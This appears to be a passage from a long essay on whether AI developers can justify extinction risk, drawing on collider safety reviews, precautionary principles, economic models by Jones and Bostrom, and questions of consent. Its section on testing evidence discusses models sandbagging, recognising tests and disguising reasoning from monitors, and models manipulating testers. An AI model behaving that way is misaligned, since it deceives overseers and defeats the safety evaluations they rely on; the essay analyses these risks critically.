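In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to smash gold nuclei together in its new Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). Some people feared that the collisions might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter containing particles called strange quarks. A negatively charged strangelet might attract ordinary nuclei, turn them into more of itself and eventually consume the Earth. After the press took up the story, the laboratory's director asked four physicists for a report. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts that one of them, Frank Wilczek, had helped to start the alarm with his published comments.

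Physicists usually answered such fears by pointing out that cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting the Moon for billions of years with at least as much energy as collider collisions, and the Moon is still there. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, noticed a gap in this argument. A strangelet made by a cosmic ray would fly off at nearly the speed of light and probably break up, whereas one made in a collider might be almost at rest and survive.

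Dar and colleagues therefore looked at cosmic rays that collide with one another in space. Some of these collisions would produce slow strangelets, which would drift into the gas that forms new stars. A strangelet inside a star would convert it and release as much energy as a supernova. Since astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, dangerous strangelets must be very rare. From this, they calculated that the chance of catastrophe over RHIC's planned ten years was at most 2 in 100 million, a bound they called "safe and stringent".

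Kent multiplied the bound by the world's population, then about six billion, and got 120 expected deaths. He doubted that any government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and he thought a small chance of killing everyone was at least as bad. Dar and colleagues had also written that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years. At the highest risk their bound allowed, the chance of destroying the Earth in that time would be about 63%.

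Brookhaven's four physicists had made a similar mistake. Kent reports that the first version of their review said bounds as weak as 1 in 5,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". A 1 in 5,000 chance of killing six billion people means 1.2 million expected deaths. The physicists removed the phrase after Kent criticised it, but as far as he knew, nobody asked the government to reconsider its approval.

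A bound is only an upper limit on the risk, so Kent was not claiming that RHIC would kill 120 people, or anyone at all. He accepted that the true risk was exactly zero if current theory was right. His test for anyone who wants to rely on a bound alone is whether they would go ahead if they knew that the risk was as high as the bound allows.

The physicists' stronger reply came from theory. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, explain that a disaster would require strange matter to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it (strangelets) to last long enough, heavy-ion collisions to be able to produce them, and their charge to be negative. Experts considered each of these conditions unlikely. Jaffe and colleagues also objected to combining worst-case assumptions, because a critic who is free to alter the laws of physics can defeat any bound. For instance,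 a strangelet that decayed after a tiny fraction of a second would vanish in space before it reached a star, but could still do harm in a laboratory. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, lists several such loopholes but agrees that none weakens the theoretical case.

The theoretical case seems to deserve more weight than the bounds, since several separate pieces of physics would have to be wrong at once for it to fail. The bounds contained a mistake. RHIC had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people could only observe a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Their corrected bound was still reassuringly low, at less than one in a trillion a year. But Ord and colleagues note that the original bound took about 30 steps to derive. Even with a 1 in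 10,000 chance of error at each step, the chance of an error somewhere was about 0.3%, far larger than the risk the bound was supposed to limit.

The same questions returned with the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that cosmic rays have already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on the Earth and 10^31 across the visible universe. They also addressed the concern about speed, because very dense stars would have stopped even fast-moving black holes, and those stars still exist. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one of the reviewers, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke elsewhere of probabilities below 10^-40. No human argument is reliable enough to justify such a figure as the overall risk.

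Ord and colleagues praised the LHC safety review for using several arguments, each of which would still hold if the one before it failed, but they wanted more analysis. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no argument that it was. A physicist could reply that the disasters were already far-fetched, and that a flaw in the review would not make them more likely. However, four of the five reviewers worked at CERN, and this reply would be more credible from people with no stake in the collider.

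Kent distinguishes between arguing that a risk is negligible and arguing that the benefits justify it, which matters for Saunders's standard. Someone might argue that what physicists would learn from RHIC justified a small risk to everyone, but they would then be conceding that the risk was not negligible. Neither laboratory made this argument.

### The precautionary principle

In environmental law, the precautionary principle supports action against unproven dangers. Governments agreed to a mild form of it in the Rio Declaration of 1992, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. A stronger form, in the Wingspread Statement of 1998, places the burden of proof on whoever proposes a potentially harmful activity. Saunders's standard resembles the stronger form, except that a developer can also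 meet it by showing a large enough benefit.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. A ban on nuclear power may lead to more pollution from coal, and patients may die of a disease while a regulator checks a new drug for side effects. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. Applied to AI, the principle would forbid both releasing a system that might kill people and withholding one that might save them.

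The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replied in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) by limiting when the principle applies. He started from the maximin rule, which tells people to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. John Rawls had argued that this rule is reasonable only under special conditions:

1. The people choosing cannot assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes.
2. They care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
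3. The other options have outcomes that they could hardly accept.

Gardiner added that the threats must be realistic, which serves the same purpose as Saunders's "reasonable arguments". Gardiner's version does not forbid everything, because it applies only when its conditions are met. If caution itself could lead to an intolerable result, then caution does not guarantee an acceptable minimum, and the rule gives no reason to prefer it.

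Gardiner's condition about gains is close to "no commensurate benefit". When it holds, Gardiner and Saunders both say the developer should stop. Sunstein has answered that this condition makes the principle correct but almost trivial, since anyone would give up a small gain to avoid a possible catastrophe. The principle is less trivial than he suggests if companies are taking such risks for small gains. But many decisions about AI involve gains that people care about a great deal. Gardiner's version does not cover those decisions, while Saunders's standard requires somebody to compare the gains with the risk.

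How much a developer gives up also depends on the alternative. Abandoning powerful AI permanently could mean losing every cure it would have found, while testing a finished model for another three months delays its benefits by that long. Gardiner's condition is much easier to satisfy for the short delay, though not from the point of view of a patient who would die during it.

### What evidence AI developers can offer

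The physicists at Los Alamos and Brookhaven could calculate from established theory. AI developers have no comparable theory of what a trained system will do. Saunders ranks the kinds of evidence they might use, from best to worst:

1. A mathematical proof that the risks are impossible
2. A solid theory of the technology that allows precise estimates of risk
3. A safety case that scientists broadly accept, combined with testing
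4. Extensive tests that try to bring out dangerous abilities and fail
5. Tests that reveal a danger, which the developers understand and can fix along with all similar problems
6. Tests that reveal a danger, followed by a patch for that particular behaviour
7. An argument for safety in which independent reviewers find serious holes
8. An argument that no independent reviewer has seen
9. "Vibes", or a feeling that the system is probably harmless after limited use

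He thinks a proof is impossible for AI because nobody knows how to state the risks mathematically, and he considers a precise theory unlikely. He calls patches "unacceptably perilous" where the danger is catastrophic, because developers who do not understand a problem cannot know how many similar ones remain. He ranks tests that find nothing above tests that find a danger the developers then understand and fix. This part of his ranking is debatable, because finding nothing may only mean that the developers did not know where to look.

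The best evidence developers can now offer comes mostly from tests, and Häggström doubts that tests can show that a system is safe. He compares OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 with LA-602. OpenAI's researchers concluded that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, but added that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks". OpenAI went ahead with the release, as the people in charge of the Trinity test had gone ahead in 1945.

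One of his criticisms is that no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet. Users kept finding new abilities in GPT-4 for months after its release. Statistics can partly make up for this. If a model passes all n tests in a sample that fairly represents real use, a developer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure. But a model with that failure rate would still fail about a thousand times in a billion uses, and a single failure might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

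The calculation also assumes that a model behaves in tests as it does in real use. Häggström argues that a capable model might recognise a test and hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. Developers can trust the results only if they already know that the model is unable or unwilling to deceive them, which is part of what they are trying to find out. Häggström notes that OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* lists sandbagging as a problem for future research.

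OpenAI and other companies have found signs that recent models recognise some tests, and in published experiments models have learned to disguise their reasoning when a monitor reads it. Both findings make a good test result weaker evidence that a model is safe, though neither shows that a particular model is hiding anything dangerous.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of being dangerous, that safe models always pass a test, and that dangerous ones pass it 10% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to about 0.1%. If dangerous models can recognise the test and always pass it, a pass is no evidence of safety, so the chance stays at 1%.

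A model that shows a dangerous ability in a test really has it, so tests can reveal danger even if they cannot establish safety. They are also more trustworthy for models too weak to deceive anyone. Häggström therefore goes too far when he calls the whole procedure useless. His third criticism, that testing already exposes the testers to the model, applies most strongly to the systems where reassurance matters most. For its staff to test safely whether a model can manipulate people, a developer would already have to know that it cannot.

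Anyone who applies Ord and colleagues' formula to AI should therefore use higher probabilities than for a collider. A 1 in 10 chance that a safety case for a very capable system contains a serious flaw does not seem pessimistic. If the chance of catastrophe given a flaw were 1 in 1,000, the overall risk would be about 1 in 10,000, however low the estimate in the safety case.

### What expert estimates are worth

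Without better evidence, people often turn to experts' personal estimates, which vary enormously. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they mean this almost literally about superhuman AI built with present methods. In 2025 and 2026, Amodei, Häggström and Hubinger all gave probabilities above 10%, though not all for the same outcome. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has put the chance of extinction below 1 in 10,000.

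Surveys taken a little earlier found a narrower range of estimates, but still substantial disagreement. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median answer was a 5% chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, specialists gave a median estimate of 3% for extinction from AI by 2100, about eight times the 0.38% median among "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects.

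The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, but there is no record of AI catastrophes. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from the laws of motion, but there are no such laws for AI. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgment, and a good record of predicting elections does not show that they can judge the chance of extinction.

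Ordinary scoring methods would not expose a bad forecaster here either. Under a common rule, the penalty is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives a 1% chance to an event whose true chance is one in a million overstates the risk by a factor of 10,000, but will almost always receive a penalty of only 0.0001.

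Price accepts that the probabilities are rough and contested, but replies that decision-makers often have nothing better and still have to choose, since waiting is also a choice. That is a fair reply to someone who wants to ignore the question until there are better estimates, but it does not make the current estimates more reliable.

If the sceptics are right that nobody can estimate the risk, then nobody can show that it is negligible, and Saunders's standard puts the burden of showing this on the developer. Sceptics could answer that unreliable numbers should not meet the critics' burden of production either. They are right about the numbers, but the critics also have arguments about how developers could lose control of a capable system, and these do not depend on probability estimates.

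A developer who wants to call the risk negligible has to be extremely confident that those arguments are wrong. Suppose it gives Hubinger's 10% estimate only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being about right, and otherwise puts the risk at zero. The overall risk is still 1 in 10,000. To bring it below one in a million, the developer would have to be more than 99.999% sure that Hubinger is wrong.

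## How large a benefit would justify a risk of extinction?

A developer that cannot show that its system's risk is negligible can still meet Saunders's standard by showing that the benefit is large enough. Powerful AI might cure diseases that kill millions of people a year and make the whole world rich. The economist Charles Jones and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have built mathematical models of how much extinction risk such gains would justify. The maximum justified risk in these models ranges from zero to nearly 100%, depending on the assumptions.

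### Economic growth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines that society can run an advanced AI for as many years as it likes. Each year of use makes everyone's consumption grow at a rate g and carries a probability δ of killing everyone. Running the AI for longer makes people richer if they survive, but makes them less likely to survive.

Weighing the benefit against the risk of extinction requires putting a dollar value on life. Jones starts from a common estimate of $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old American with 40 years left, or about $250,000 a year. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption.

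Suppose that g is 10%, five times the average American growth rate of the past 150 years, and that δ is 1%. Running the AI for another year then raises consumption in every future year by 10%. It also gives people a 1% chance of losing those future years. Each year is worth six times its consumption, so the expected loss is 6% of each year's consumption. The gain is larger, so society should go ahead. If δ is 2%, the loss is 12%, and society should switch the AI off at once.

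The value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, rises above six as people get richer, because extra money adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying. Jones's rule is to keep using the AI until this value reaches g/δ, which is 10 when g is 10% and δ is 1%.

How soon this happens depends on risk aversion, a measure of how quickly the value of extra money declines as a person gets richer. With a risk aversion of 1 ("log utility"), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. Consumption then has to grow 55-fold to raise the value of a year of life from 6 to 10. That takes 40 years at 10% a year, and humanity has about a 67% chance of surviving a 1% annual risk for that long. With a risk aversion of 2 or 3, each doubling adds less than the last, and society should stop much earlier.

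| Risk aversion | Years of use | Rise in consumption | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If δ is 2%, the accepted risk is zero in every row. Jones calls both values of δ "completely made up" and does not offer the results as policy advice, but they show how accurate an estimate of the danger would have to be. A society with log utility would accept a one in three chance of extinction if the yearly risk were 1% and none if it were 2%, and nobody can currently distinguish a yearly risk of 1% from one of 2%.

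### Longer lives

In Jones's second model, the AI carries a single risk of extinction when society adopts it. Growth justifies so little danger when risk aversion is 2 or more because wealth can then improve a life only up to a point. With a risk aversion of 2, a year of life is worth 6 on Jones's scale at today's consumption and 7 at unlimited consumption. Even if the economy would otherwise never grow, a gamble on unlimited wealth would be worth taking only if the chance of extinction was below one in seven, or about 14%. If the economy would grow by 2% a year anyway, people would get much of the gain without the gamble, and the limit falls to 7.1%.

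The table gives the highest one-off risk that the model accepts for three possible benefits.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

For risk-averse people, halving the death rate matters far more than unlimited wealth, because an extra year of life does not lose its value as an extra dollar does. Jones assumes that each person has a 1% chance of dying each year and discounts the future at an effective rate of another 1%, so an average lifetime is worth 1/0.02, or 50 years at today's value. Halving the death rate raises that to 1/0.015, or about 67 years. A gamble between 67 years and extinction is better than a certain 50 years if the chance of extinction is below 25%, and faster growth raises that limit slightly.

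In Jones's model, people who care more about the distant future accept less risk if AI only makes them richer, but they can accept much more if it also lowers the death rate. With a risk aversion of 2, the highest risk of extinction they would accept for unlimited consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% when they discount the future much less. If AI also halves the death rate, that limit rises to 91%, partly because the model keeps the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. Jones also gives an example without this population growth effect, in which the same number of people are born each year and AI raises their lifespan from 100 years to 200. Someone who counted all future years equally would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction for this, since every later generation would gain too.

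Both results depend on the assumption that humanity can have the longer lives only by taking the risk. If it could have them a century later by a safer route, it would lose a century of the benefit by waiting, rather than risk losing all of it through extinction. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until researchers can make AI safer, but his models do not include that option.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

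*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) considers superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who might die in surgery but will certainly die without it. He rejects critics' common comparison of building superintelligence to Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play roulette is safe. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies, and Bostrom answers that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

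About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence would have saved them all, delaying it by a year would result in nearly as many deaths as the 80 million expected deaths from a 1% chance of killing everyone on Earth.

Bostrom's first model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left. If medicine could stop ageing, so that everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country (about 0.07% a year), people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

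(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%.

If superintelligence added only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the limit would fall to 33%. It would go back up to 67% if life after the launch was also twice as good. But with a risk aversion of 2 in Jones's model, even unlimited wealth makes a year of life only one-sixth better, so most of that improvement would have to come from better health or something else that people cannot now buy.

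These limits are break-even points, where the expected gain equals the expected loss. Saunders's original tenfold margin would require an expected gain of ten years of life for every year of expected loss. The limit would then be about 77% for the 1,400-year lifespan and about 5% for the extra 20 years.

Discounting also lowers the limit substantially. If each future year counts 3% less than the one before, 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 years at today's value and 40 years are worth about 18, so the limit falls from 97% to about 44%. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the limit rises to about 72%.

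Bostrom then allows for risk aversion about length of life, because few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. His medium setting, taken from health economics, lowers the limit from 72% to about 61%. That degree of risk aversion is fairly mild. Someone with it would turn down the coin toss but would still accept up to a 40% chance of immediate death to double the value of the life ahead of her, and many people would surely demand better odds.

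### How long to wait

Waiting exposes people to all the other causes of death, but it also gives researchers time to make the launch safer. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) describes the same trade-off.

Suppose a launch today has a 20% chance of killing everyone and safety research cuts this risk by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk by two percentage points, to 18%. But in Bostrom's model, 2.5% of people die each year from other causes and miss the longer life. The two effects nearly cancel out, and the best wait is about eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the first year of waiting lowers it by five percentage points, and the best wait is more than nine years.

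| Yearly cut in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

The optimal wait is longest when safety research progresses at an intermediate rate, because waiting is pointless if research achieves nothing and a short wait is enough if it works very quickly. The table leaves out discounting. With no safety progress and a starting risk of 50%, adding a 3% discount rate changes the model's optimal choice from launching now to never launching.

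The model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Bostrom gets his death rate of 2.5% a year by dividing one by the 40 years that the average person has left, as if people were equally likely to die at any age. But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of the world's population a year. Using 0.8% in Bostrom's formula lengthens the best wait in the first example from eight months to about eleven years. The true best wait would be somewhat shorter, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they get older, but it would still be years.

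Bostrom also expects safety research to progress fastest just after AGI is built, because researchers can then study AGI itself, rather than only weaker systems, and use it to help with their work. He expects a few months of very fast progress, then about a year of fairly fast progress, and much slower progress after that. In most of his scenarios, the best pause after AGI arrives lasts between a few months and a few years. In many of them, it is also best to reach AGI sooner so that the fast progress can begin. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He thinks the length of the pause should depend on safety tests, and warns that a badly designed pause could push the work into less careful hands or turn into a permanent ban.

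This advice depends on two things that nobody has measured: how much faster safety research would go once AGI exists, and whether a finished system would be harmless until its developers deployed it. If the system could manipulate its testers, as Häggström fears, it would already be dangerous during the pause, and reaching AGI sooner would bring forward part of the danger along with the research.

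### Is a higher life expectancy enough?

In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic compared a gamble with a 97% chance of extinction to a deal that scores equally well in Bostrom's first model. In the deal, someone kills 97% of humanity, chosen at random, and the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Beforehand, everyone's life expectancy is 0.03 × 1,400, or 42 years, slightly more than the 40 they would otherwise expect. The critic thought that almost everyone would find this deal horrible, and that the gamble was even worse because the deal would at least leave survivors who could have descendants.

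Bostrom replied that he had not called a 97% risk acceptable. The figure is only the risk below which a launch would raise life expectancy. He added the later models because the first one ignores much, including how the benefits are distributed. He also suggested that there may be a moral difference between setting out to kill people and allowing technology to advance.

Bostrom is right about the figure, but he concedes that raising everyone's life expectancy is not enough to justify a risk. This is also a problem for ex ante contractualists, because if they ask only whether a choice is in each person's interest beforehand, their test seems to permit even the random killing.

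Critics also complained that the paper's language is stronger than its models support. The abstract says that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting", and Bostrom presents the surgery comparison as the correct one without repeating that it depends on counting only existing people. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström expects readers to take the paper as a case for rushing and thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this part of the analysis first. Bostrom does write in his conclusion that the models alone do not support any particular policy.

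### Future generations

The paper surprised many readers because Bostrom had become known for the opposite emphasis. Häggström quotes Bostrom's 2013 estimate that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. Bostrom was then taking what he calls an impersonal view, which also counts everyone who might live in the future. On that estimate, a year's delay that caused 62 million deaths would be justified if it lowered the risk by even that much.

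Few people would go that far, but the person-affecting view, on which only the wellbeing of existing people matters, is also extreme. One critic in the LessWrong discussion imagined that everyone became infertile and lived happily until they died. On the person-affecting view, little would have gone wrong, but the critic was confident that practically any politician would call it a catastrophe.

Bostrom answered that governments do not act as if future people counted equally. They spend far more on their current citizens than on storing nuclear waste or preventing climate change, and they often leave later generations with large debts. He treats the person-affecting view as one of several moral theories represented in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly whose delegates negotiate over what to do. He said he did not endorse the view as a complete account of morality.

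The critic claimed only that people are not indifferent to extinction, not that they care about future generations as much as about themselves. Even a little concern changes the results considerably. Another commenter reimplemented Bostrom's model, assuming that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the wait before launch increased from eight months to eleven years. The longer wait reduced life expectancy from 1,120 years to 1,008, and reduced the chance that the launch would cause extinction from about 19% to about 6%.

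Waiting would be a real sacrifice. At the model's death rate, about a quarter of the people alive today would die during those eleven years, though at the actual rate it would be closer to a tenth. A person-affecting utilitarian could reasonably object on their behalf. But someone who gives even moderate weight to humanity's survival has a strong reason to wait, even without counting the trillions of people who might someday live in other galaxies.

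### What people want from a longer life

The models also assume that existing people care mainly about how long and how well they live. Häggström doubts this. If you asked an average person what chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 she would accept in return for living to 1,000, he expects that she would not say 95%, 20% or even 1%, and would think the question absurd. (He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.)

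Bostrom's own evidence gives Häggström some support here, though Häggström has no survey of his own. Bostrom rejects the view that years after about seventy add little to a life, partly because of a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This shows that very old people want to go on living, but people who will not trade two months for excellent health may also be unwilling to stake all their remaining time on a much longer life.

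Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in the LessWrong discussion that people also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Bostrom had argued in the paper that concern for family roughly cancels out. Grandparents may want a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, who have time to wait, while the grandchildren may want an earlier one for the sake of their grandparents. That argument works for concern about people now alive, but many people also hope that their family, country or culture will outlast them, and no opposite wish cancels that hope.

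Several commenters objected that the models treat death as the worst outcome. For example, a small group that controlled a superintelligence might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If such outcomes were likely enough, all the models' limits on acceptable risk would have to be lower. However, Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so the chance of losing control could be higher than the chance of extinction in his formulas.

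### Evidence for the benefits

Saunders asks developers to assess benefits as rigorously as risks. Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years is how long people would live if ageing no longer made them more likely to die. It doesn't show whether AI could bring that about, and nobody has tested a treatment that lets people live that long. Jones chose his halved death rate as an illustration. He wrote in 2023 that AI was already helping with protein folding, drug discovery and the reading of medical images. Such work is a good reason to expect new treatments, but it falls far short of showing that AI will double the human lifespan.

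Treatments also take time to save lives. Bostrom expects that systems slightly weaker than AGI would not reduce death rates quickly, because new medicines have to pass clinical trials and then reach billions of people. In his main models, however, the death rate drops as soon as superintelligence is successfully launched. A superintelligence might well speed up trials and manufacturing, but it could hardly make them instantaneous.

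Jones observes that the danger and the benefits of AI probably go together, since a system able to transform living standards is also the kind most likely to threaten human survival. So a developer cannot weigh the benefits of a superintelligence against the risk of a much weaker system. If it expects its next model to be too limited to escape human control, it should not count a cure for old age among that model's benefits.

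### Safer ways to get the same benefits

Early successes in protein folding came from specialised programs, which suggests that AI could improve medicine without becoming a superintelligence. Commenters on Bostrom's paper criticised him for treating this as a side issue. He works through dozens of combinations of risk and safety progress, but he never estimates the chance that specialised AI or ordinary research will find treatments for ageing in the next few decades.

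Bostrom agrees that such treatments would make a large difference. If people became confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, since most of them would still be alive to benefit. But he notes that research on ageing has been slow so far. He hopes that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, and sees this as another reason to pause late instead of early.

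To show that a benefit is commensurate, a developer must therefore say what would happen if it did not launch now. The table gives the highest risk at which launching now produces the most expected years of life for people alive today. It leaves out discounting and, in the last row, uses the actual death rate of about 0.8% a year.

| Alternative to launching now | Years of life if the launch succeeds | Highest risk |
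|---|---|---|
| Never launching, with 40 years left | 1,400 | 97% |
| Never launching, with 40 years left | 60 | 33% |
| Safer medical tools that raise the 40 years to 55 | 60 | 8% |
| Launching a year later at half the risk | 1,400 | 1.4% |

The benefit is the same 1,400 years in the first and last rows. Someone who refuses the risk loses nearly all of those years in the first row, but in the last row she loses them only if she dies during the year. The last row applies to any developer that could wait and expects waiting to make its system much safer.

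Nobody has shown that a year of research would halve the risk. If it would cut the risk by only a tenth, launching now would be better than waiting at any risk below about 7%. To justify a higher risk, even to people who care only about their own lifespan, a developer would have to show that waiting would reduce the risk by even less, or that it cannot wait.

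## Must the benefit reach those at risk, and must they agree?

Even if a developer could show in this way that an early launch is a good gamble for people, it would not have asked whether they want to take it. In an online debate about AI companies, one participant imagined a machine with a 49% chance of killing you and a 51% chance of making you immortal. The participant argued that pointing it at you without permission would be a terrible crime, that you could rightly defend yourself, and that AI executives were doing the same thing on a much larger scale.

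If "immortal" means only the 1,400 years in Bostrom's model, the machine raises the life expectancy of someone with 40 years left to 0.51 × 1,400, or 714 years. The benefit also goes to the person who runs the risk, so nobody else gains by endangering her. But she has not agreed, and that alone seems enough to make using the machine on her wrong.

Another participant replied that societies often impose deadly risks without everyone's consent. Vaccines occasionally kill, and doctors give them to children who are too young to consent. Governments accept some deaths when they set environmental and safety rules, and the Allies killed civilians in the Second World War.

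These examples show that consent is not always necessary, but they do not justify the machine. A parent decides about a vaccine because a baby cannot, and is supposed to decide for the baby's sake, whereas the person in front of the machine can decide for herself. The risk from an approved vaccine is also tiny, and usually smaller than the risk from the disease. The wartime example is weaker, since many people think some of the bombing was wrong.

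In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, Knutsson (2025) treats consent as one of several considerations. A risk is harder to justify if the possible harm is great, the person exposed has not agreed, someone else gets the benefit, or the person deciding gains from it. Someone who risks another person's life to make himself a fortune does a serious wrong.

The kind of benefit matters too. In Knutsson's example, a driver slightly increases the danger to pedestrians by hurrying an injured person to hospital to save her from chronic pain. Doing so seems right, but it would be wrong to drive the same way just to give a passenger more pleasure. Knutsson calls a benefit that relieves nothing bad a "pure benefit". By this reasoning, a developer has a better case for endangering people to cure diseases than to make comfortable people richer.

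### Why medical consent does not transfer

In medicine, informed consent gives the patient a veto. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* points out that a single patient without medical expertise can refuse a treatment that many expert physicians recommend. The treatment affects her body, and her refusal does not stop anyone else from being treated.

Giving each person a veto is unworkable when a project affects many people. Suppose a project affects 1,000 people and each independently has a 99% chance of agreeing to it. The chance that they all agree is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. For a project that affects eight billion people, the chance is effectively zero.

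Häggström writes that if everyone had a veto, no large project could go ahead, and the technological progress that has made the world richer would stop. But Hansson objects to calling anything less than a veto "informed consent", because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". A veto over AI would also give each person power over everyone else, since someone who blocked a superintelligence would be deciding for patients who might have lived to benefit from it.

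It is also difficult for consent to be informed. In *Consenting to Geoengineering*, Wong asks how people could validly consent to large-scale interventions in the climate, such as adding sulphate particles to the atmosphere, when scientists are deeply uncertain about the effects and nobody can avoid them. Häggström considers such interventions perhaps the closest parallel to superhuman AI. A surgeon can usually tell a patient how often people die during an operation, but an AI developer can offer only expert guesses, which vary enormously.

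People also tend to be asked for consent only after somebody has prepared a proposal. If their only choices were to launch superintelligence now or never, they might choose now, even if most would rather wait five years or develop specialised medical tools first. A fair procedure would let them help decide what the options are.

Informed consent remains useful where a company deals with people individually, as it does with employees and customers. A developer could tell its engineers what it knows about the danger and let them leave.

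### Substitutes for individual consent

Wong distinguishes explicit consent, which people actually give, from two substitutes. One is implied consent, which others infer from what people do or fail to do. Few of the hundreds of millions of people who use chatbots would agree that doing so means they have accepted the risk from AI, and the farmer has never used one. Failing to protest is a sign of agreement only if people know about the risk and could stop it by objecting.

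The other substitute is hypothetical consent, meaning what people would agree to if they were well informed and thought clearly. Hansson's fair exchange of risks and ex ante contractualism rely on a similar idea. Hypothetical consent works well for an unconscious patient, because a surgeon can be nearly sure that she would want to live. But once she is awake, the surgeon has to ask her, even if he is certain what she ought to say.

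Häggström imagines an advocate of early launch who says that people are confused about what they really want and that Bostrom's analysis comes closer to their true preferences. Häggström calls this paternalism. He does not oppose all paternalism, but he rejects taking a 95% chance of killing everyone in order to give people very long lives.

He asks for the actual agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. Requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, which he thinks goes too far. In his 2025 paper, he had called for elections in which the risk from AI was a central issue and voters were well informed, but found that neither condition was met. He thinks the public should have a say even if AI never kills anyone, because success would disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society.

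If 60% of the world agreed, the other 3.2 billion people would still face a risk they had not accepted. Häggström could answer that democracies often make decisions this way, even about war. Wong distinguishes two purposes of consent, to make a decision legitimate and to justify a risk to the person who faces it. A fair vote might achieve the first without the second. The farmer might accept that his vote had counted as much as anyone else's and still ask why he should risk death for something he did not want.

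The same difficulty arises if each person states a Faust parameter, the highest chance of extinction that she would accept. If governments used the median answer as the limit, up to half the population could face a greater risk than they would accept. Only a limit set at the lowest answer would be acceptable to everyone, but somebody would surely answer zero, and that person would again have a veto.

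Some advocates of collective consent would give each person a say that depends on how much they have at stake. This would stop the owner of a worthless field from blocking a project that other people need to survive. When the risk is extinction, everyone's life is at stake, so the rule comes close to giving each person one vote, though people still differ in how much they would gain from AI and how long they can wait for it.

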